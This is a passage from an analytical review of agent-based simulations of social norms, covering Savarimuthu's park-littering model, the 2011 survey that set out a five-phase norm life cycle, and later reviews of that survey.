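In a third experiment, both versions add a source of public information, such as a newspaper, that periodically reports the state of the park. When the park is dirty enough, non-litterers who don't normally punish may start to do so. Each has a vengefulness score, and an agent with a score of 8 punishes eight out of ten litterers it meets. The threshold is more than 50 acts of littering per 1,000 iterations in the short paper and a park condition below 0.75 in the longer version. An agent that punishes loses 0.1 points.

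With this news, 10% regular punishers were enough to stop littering in the short paper and 5% in the longer version, although the same percentages of punishers failed without it. Where the regular punishers could succeed alone, the news made the society converge faster.

The extra punishers roughly account for the effect. If vengefulness is spread evenly from 0 to 9, as autonomy is, the 40 other non-litterers in the short paper punish 45% of the time, which makes them equivalent to 18 full-time punishers. Adding the ten regular punishers gives 28, and 25 were enough in the earlier experiment. In the longer version, 45 part-time punishers and five regular ones are equivalent to about 25, well above the ten that were enough there. The news helps because most of these agents then have to punish only while the park is dirty.

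Savarimuthu and colleagues call this common knowledge and cite Michael Chwe's work on its role in coordination. The term usually means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Such knowledge helps people who will act only if they expect others to join them. The agents in the park have no such expectations and respond only to the park's condition, so a private message to each of them would work as well as a newspaper.

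### Small offences and cheap punishment

Savarimuthu and colleagues meant the littering model to test a claim by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that social norms are best at preventing small offences that people lose little by punishing. They concluded that their results agree with it. They varied the punisher's loss but kept the gain from littering and its harm fixed within each version, so the experiments test only the part of the claim about the punisher's loss.

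In both versions, a cost of 0.1 is low enough for punishment to succeed and a cost of 10 is too high. Between those values, whether it succeeds depends on how many points punishers have to spare. In the longer version, punishment succeeds even at a cost of 1, which equals the extra points an agent gets by littering.

The failure of punishment that uses many points is also unsurprising in this model, since punishers punish until they run low on points and then have to become litterers. With people, the difficulty often starts earlier because everyone would like someone else to do the punishing, whereas punishers in the park can't leave it to others. A model in which agents decide whether punishing is worth the points would be a better test of Axelrod's claim, and it might well show norms failing even when punishment uses far fewer points.

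Axelrod's own 1986 simulation of norms had already proved fragile. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) programmed it again and could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters. The reversals between the two littering papers are of the same kind, and neither paper reports how many runs each line in its graphs is based on. Savarimuthu and colleagues did describe their results as preliminary.

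They recommend laws instead of social norms for offences that are a heavy burden to punish, and give honour killing as an example. This is a strange example, because an honour killing is a punishment that relatives carry out, at great loss to themselves, to enforce a social norm. The simulations also contain no police or courts, so they can't show whether a law would have kept the park clean where the punishers failed.

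## The 2011 survey of norm simulations and its reception

Each of Savarimuthu's simulations covers only part of a norm's history. In the role-model runs, a norm spreads without anyone enforcing it, while in the park simulation, agents enforce a norm that half of them follow from the start. Other researchers' models cover different parts, which makes their results hard to compare. In *A categorization of simulation works on norms* (2009), Savarimuthu and Cranefield proposed a life cycle for norms and discussed the mechanisms that researchers had used to study its parts. They wrote the paper for a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Its abstract lists four phases: creation, spreading, enforcement and emergence. The longer version they published in a journal in 2011 has five, with identification between creation and spreading.

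### One norm through five phases

People used the file-sharing network Gnutella to download files from one another's computers. Balke and colleagues describe its informal norm that anyone who downloads a file should then make it available to others.

In the creation phase, the network's designer might build this norm into the software, a leader might prescribe it, or a norm entrepreneur, a user who thinks sharing would benefit everyone, might propose it. In the identification phase, a newcomer whom nobody has told about the norm works it out, perhaps after seeing others refuse requests from users who share nothing. The norm spreads as users recommend it or copy each other. Users enforce it by denying files to those who don't share or by blacklisting them. The norm emerges when the proportion of users who follow it passes the researcher's threshold.

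Gnutella's norm of sharing files did not reach even the lowest threshold for emergence in the survey (35%). Balke and colleagues cite Adar and Huberman's finding that 70% of users shared no files, so at most 30% followed the norm. By their definition, emergence also requires most agents to recognise that many others follow the norm. None of Savarimuthu's models from 2007 and 2008 includes a check for this.

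The phases can overlap. Onlookers who see a punishment learn that there is a norm, so enforcement also helps with identification and spreading. A norm can later decline because it no longer serves a purpose or nobody enforces it, and the cycle starts again when someone proposes a replacement.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink had already proposed a three-stage life cycle for norms in 1998. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the stages as emergence, a cascade of adoption, and internalisation, when people follow the norm from conviction. Emergence is therefore the first stage for Finnemore and Sikkink but the last for Savarimuthu and Cranefield. If a few Gnutella users had campaigned for sharing, Finnemore and Sikkink could have called that emergence, whereas in the survey's sense the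 norm would have emerged only once enough users shared. The survey's cycle also has no phase for internalisation. A society that shares files for fear of the blacklist and one that shares from conviction both complete the cycle, although they would behave differently if the blacklist disappeared.

### Nine kinds of mechanism

Savarimuthu and Cranefield also sorted the models by mechanism, into nine categories. In off-line design, the programmer gives agents a norm before the simulation starts. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, for example, compared a society with a finders-keepers norm to one that had none. Under leadership and entrepreneurship, some agents recommend norms to others. Learning agents repeat actions that have worked well or copy successful agents. Agents in cognitive models reason about which norms exist and whether to obey them. In models of culture and evolution,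 agents acquire norms from parents, leaders or peers. Sanctions penalize violators. Reputation lets agents avoid known violators, and in models with emotion, violators feel guilt or embarrassment. Network topology is the pattern of who can meet, observe or advise whom, and it affects all five phases.

Leaders' influence over norms differs between models. In Verhagen's model, an agent announces what it is about to do, everyone can send it feedback, and it may give the leader's feedback more weight. In Matthew Hoffmann's 2003 model, an entrepreneur recommends a norm to part of the population. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget report in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (2019) that agents replaced their worst-performing rule with the recommended one, and that the new norm took hold even when another was already established, as long as the entrepreneurs reached about 30% of the population.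 The entrepreneurs determined which norm took hold but not how quickly. Morris-Martin and colleagues add that someone could use entrepreneurs to undermine a society. A role model in Savarimuthu's runs has less influence over the content of the norm, because agents follow the role model only while responders accept its offers.

In many learning models, agents play a simple game repeatedly. Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau found that when several actions had equal payoffs, each became the norm equally often, and that agreement took longer when agents had more actions available. Savarimuthu and Cranefield's main criticism in the survey is that agents in models of this kind have no expectations about one another, so they can't tell a norm from a strategy that happens to have a high payoff.

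Suppose one Gnutella user shares files only because sharing has brought it faster downloads, while another also expects everyone to share. Counting sharers doesn't distinguish the two. But if a neighbour stops sharing, the second user has a reason to complain or to refuse the neighbour files, while the first has no reason to react until its own downloads slow.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Habits that benefit the individual are enough to stop drivers from colliding, but not to keep a park clean when agents gain from littering. Morris-Martin and colleagues define a norm simply as behaviour that is common in a society, but they share the doubt raised in the survey, asking whether researchers can safely say that a norm has emerged when the agents have no concept of one.

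Findings about networks depend on the mechanism too. Under the role-model rule, agents with more links converged faster. But Morris-Martin and colleagues report that when Mukherjee and colleagues had agents on a grid learn from their own games, norms emerged faster with smaller neighbourhoods. An agent looking for a role model benefits from a wide choice, whereas one that learns by playing probably reaches agreement sooner with a few partners it meets repeatedly. Small neighbourhoods can also let an isolated group keep its own norm while the rest of the society agrees on another. Balke and colleagues point out that most models place each agent in a single group, although people belong to several at once, such as colleagues, neighbours and a hobby group, each of which may have a different structure.

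### The survey applied to Savarimuthu's own models

Without sanctions, the role-model rule can produce at most a convention in the survey's sense, and perhaps not even that, because a convention also requires expectations. A follower knows how often its neighbour's offers have succeeded, but it has no expectations about that neighbour's future offers and wouldn't object if they changed. The criticism of learning agents therefore also applies to Savarimuthu's own model.

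In most models of this type, "norm" is only the researcher's label, applied after seeing that the agents behave alike. Morris-Martin and colleagues know of no papers except Savarimuthu's that call the agents' stored ranges a "proposal norm" and an "acceptance norm". The names make the models easier to follow, but an agent with a proposal norm does not represent the idea that others ought to share it.

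In the survey's summary table, the role-model rule has no entry under norm creation. This fits the life cycle, since no leader or entrepreneur proposes the norm and the agents start with random offers. Morris-Martin and colleagues would presumably count those random offers as creation, because they use the word for an agent's starting strategy in models without an explicit concept of a norm. The entry could arguably also be off-line design, because the designers fixed the range of 45 to 55 dollars that responders accept.

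The survey's table contradicts its text on the 2009 model, in which agents move about and collide. The table gives the model a fixed population and no coexisting norms, but in the text Savarimuthu and Cranefield credit it with both changing membership and coexisting norms. The text is more accurate, because newcomers replace agents that die, and two norms coexisted after the societies merged when lifetimes were short. "Fixed" could refer to the total number of agents, which stays the same, but no similar reading explains the entry on coexistence. The errors are small, but they make two topics that Savarimuthu had already started to study look like gaps in the research.

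### Recommendations

Savarimuthu and Cranefield recommended that future models use richer representations of norms. An agent whose norm is a number, or a choice between littering and not littering, can't represent who must do what under which circumstances. They also wanted models in which norms change and agents join and leave the society. In 2019, Morris-Martin and colleagues reported that later models had followed some of the survey's recommendations.

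Another recommendation was to build simulations from interchangeable components. Balke and colleagues repeated it in 2013 with the example of a researcher who combines an entrepreneur who creates norms with imitation to spread them and reputation to enforce them, then replaces reputation with punishment to see whether the society converges faster. Savarimuthu's two littering papers are a good argument for this, because their results disagree and interchangeable components would have let a researcher change one rule at a time.

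Savarimuthu worked on the identification phase himself, with agents that infer norms from the sanctions they see. *Engineering the emergence of norms* (2017), by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, describes the method. A newcomer records the events around it. When it sees one agent punish another, it picks out what the punished agent did beforehand, and an algorithm searches these sequences for patterns that suggest a norm. The newcomer then asks other agents whether the norm exists. The method has trouble when violations are rare, so norms are harder to discover in a society that obeys them well. It also has trouble when punishment comes long after the offence, or when the newcomer doesn't recognise it as punishment. In two versions from 2010, the agents had only four and eight possible actions, far fewer than a visitor to a real park has.

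### Other surveys of the same period

Neumann (2008), in *Homo Socionicus*, had examined simulation models of norms from the perspective of social theory. Agent-based models belong to methodological individualism, which explains social phenomena by the actions of individuals. The sociologists Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons started instead from the norms and roles that a society gives its members. Neumann asked how far the models can accommodate norms of this kind. This question is more basic than which phases a model covers, because a model could cover all five and still represent norms only as individual habits. The survey's criticism of learning agents is similar to this concern.

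Hollander and Wu also published a broader survey in 2011. Haynes and colleagues describe Hollander and Wu's survey as a high-level overview that discusses emergence, punishment and spreading only briefly, and consider Savarimuthu and Cranefield's more focused on how norms emerge.

### How later reviewers changed the life cycle

Balke and colleagues adopted all five of the survey's phases in a 2013 chapter, but Savarimuthu and Cranefield were two of its seven authors, so this is not independent support. The chapter extends the survey's treatment of enforcement to include violators who punish themselves. It also cites Balke and Villatoro's argument that models should specify who observes a violation and who decides on the penalty, as well as who carries it out.

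It also describes a "norm bootstrapping problem" in research on norm identification. Agents can learn norms only if norms are already present or the agents can invent them. In experiments up to then, researchers had built in the norms the agents were supposed to find, so a method that succeeded there might fail elsewhere. Balke and colleagues suggest letting people control some agents and bring their own norms into the simulation, which would be a much harder test for a method like Savarimuthu's.

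Later reviewers outside Savarimuthu's group divided up the subject in their own ways:

| Review | Stages |
|---|---|
| Savarimuthu and Cranefield | creation, identification, spreading, enforcement, emergence |
| Haynes and colleagues | detection, evaluation, encouragement or discouragement |
| Morris-Martin and colleagues, implicit norms | creation, propagation, emergence |
| Morris-Martin and colleagues, explicit norms | creation, identification, adoption, propagation, emergence |
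| Cordova and colleagues | creation, diffusion, internalisation, forgetting, transformation |

Haynes and colleagues cite the survey mainly to distinguish their approach from it. They write for designers who want to use the norms that arise in a system, so their steps include judging whether a norm is beneficial. The survey's cycle has no such step, and a harmful norm can pass through all five phases. They give duelling as an example of a norm so strong that many army officers broke the law to comply with it.

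They do use the survey when discussing identification, and credit it with distinguishing three ways to learn a norm. A visitor who doesn't know that a park forbids walking on the grass may find out by being punished, by reading a sign or by watching others. They also suggest that methods for discovering existing norms, including Savarimuthu's, should be able to detect norms that are still emerging. This seems doubtful for the last step of his method, in which the newcomer checks its guess with agents that already know the norm. While a norm is forming, there may be no such agents, or they may disagree.

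Morris-Martin and colleagues make more use of the life cycle, but they object to defining emergence as the point at which a norm reaches a threshold. They redefine it as the whole process leading to that point, starting with the norm's creation. The disagreement is partly verbal, since the survey covers the same process in its earlier phases. The new definition also makes the term ambiguous, because "emergence" is still the name of the last stage in both of their cycles. Their concern about stability has more substance, because researchers usually declare that a norm has emerged as soon as it passes the threshold and rarely specify how long it must stay above it.

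Their division into two cycles is an improvement. An agent stores an explicit norm as a norm and can decide whether to adopt it, whereas an implicit norm is only a way of behaving, so the agent has nothing to adopt. Savarimuthu's early models all use implicit norms. Neither cycle has an enforcement phase, because Morris-Martin and colleagues treat punishment as a way of spreading norms, alongside advisers, role models and learning from interaction. That fits the littering model, where punishment converts litterers. But a society may also need punishment to maintain a norm that everyone already follows, and a separate enforcement phase could represent this.

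Morris-Martin and colleagues also classify six of Savarimuthu's models, all as having agents with low cognitive ability. Some of their descriptions are inaccurate. They report that he found scale-free networks better suited to spreading norms, but in the role-model paper, random networks did about equally well. They also say the punishers in the littering model choose whether to bear the cost of punishing, but under the published rules, the agents don't weigh that cost.

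Cordova and colleagues mention an earlier review of the norm life cycle, evidently the 2011 survey, but build their own cycle from eight proposals about human societies instead of using its phases. Emergence covers the first three phases of their cycle, so a norm has to be internalised as well as widespread to count as emerged. The last two phases cover norms disappearing or changing. They review 39 papers out of 304 search results. They exclude 29 papers because they averaged less than one citation per year since publication, so the review favours work that was already well known.

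Their account of how norms spread among people also includes advisers and role models. In it, an adviser persuades and teaches, and a role model may be a celebrity whom others admire. Savarimuthu's adviser only calculates an average, and his role models are just successful neighbours, so the shared names are not evidence that the simulations capture how people influence each other.
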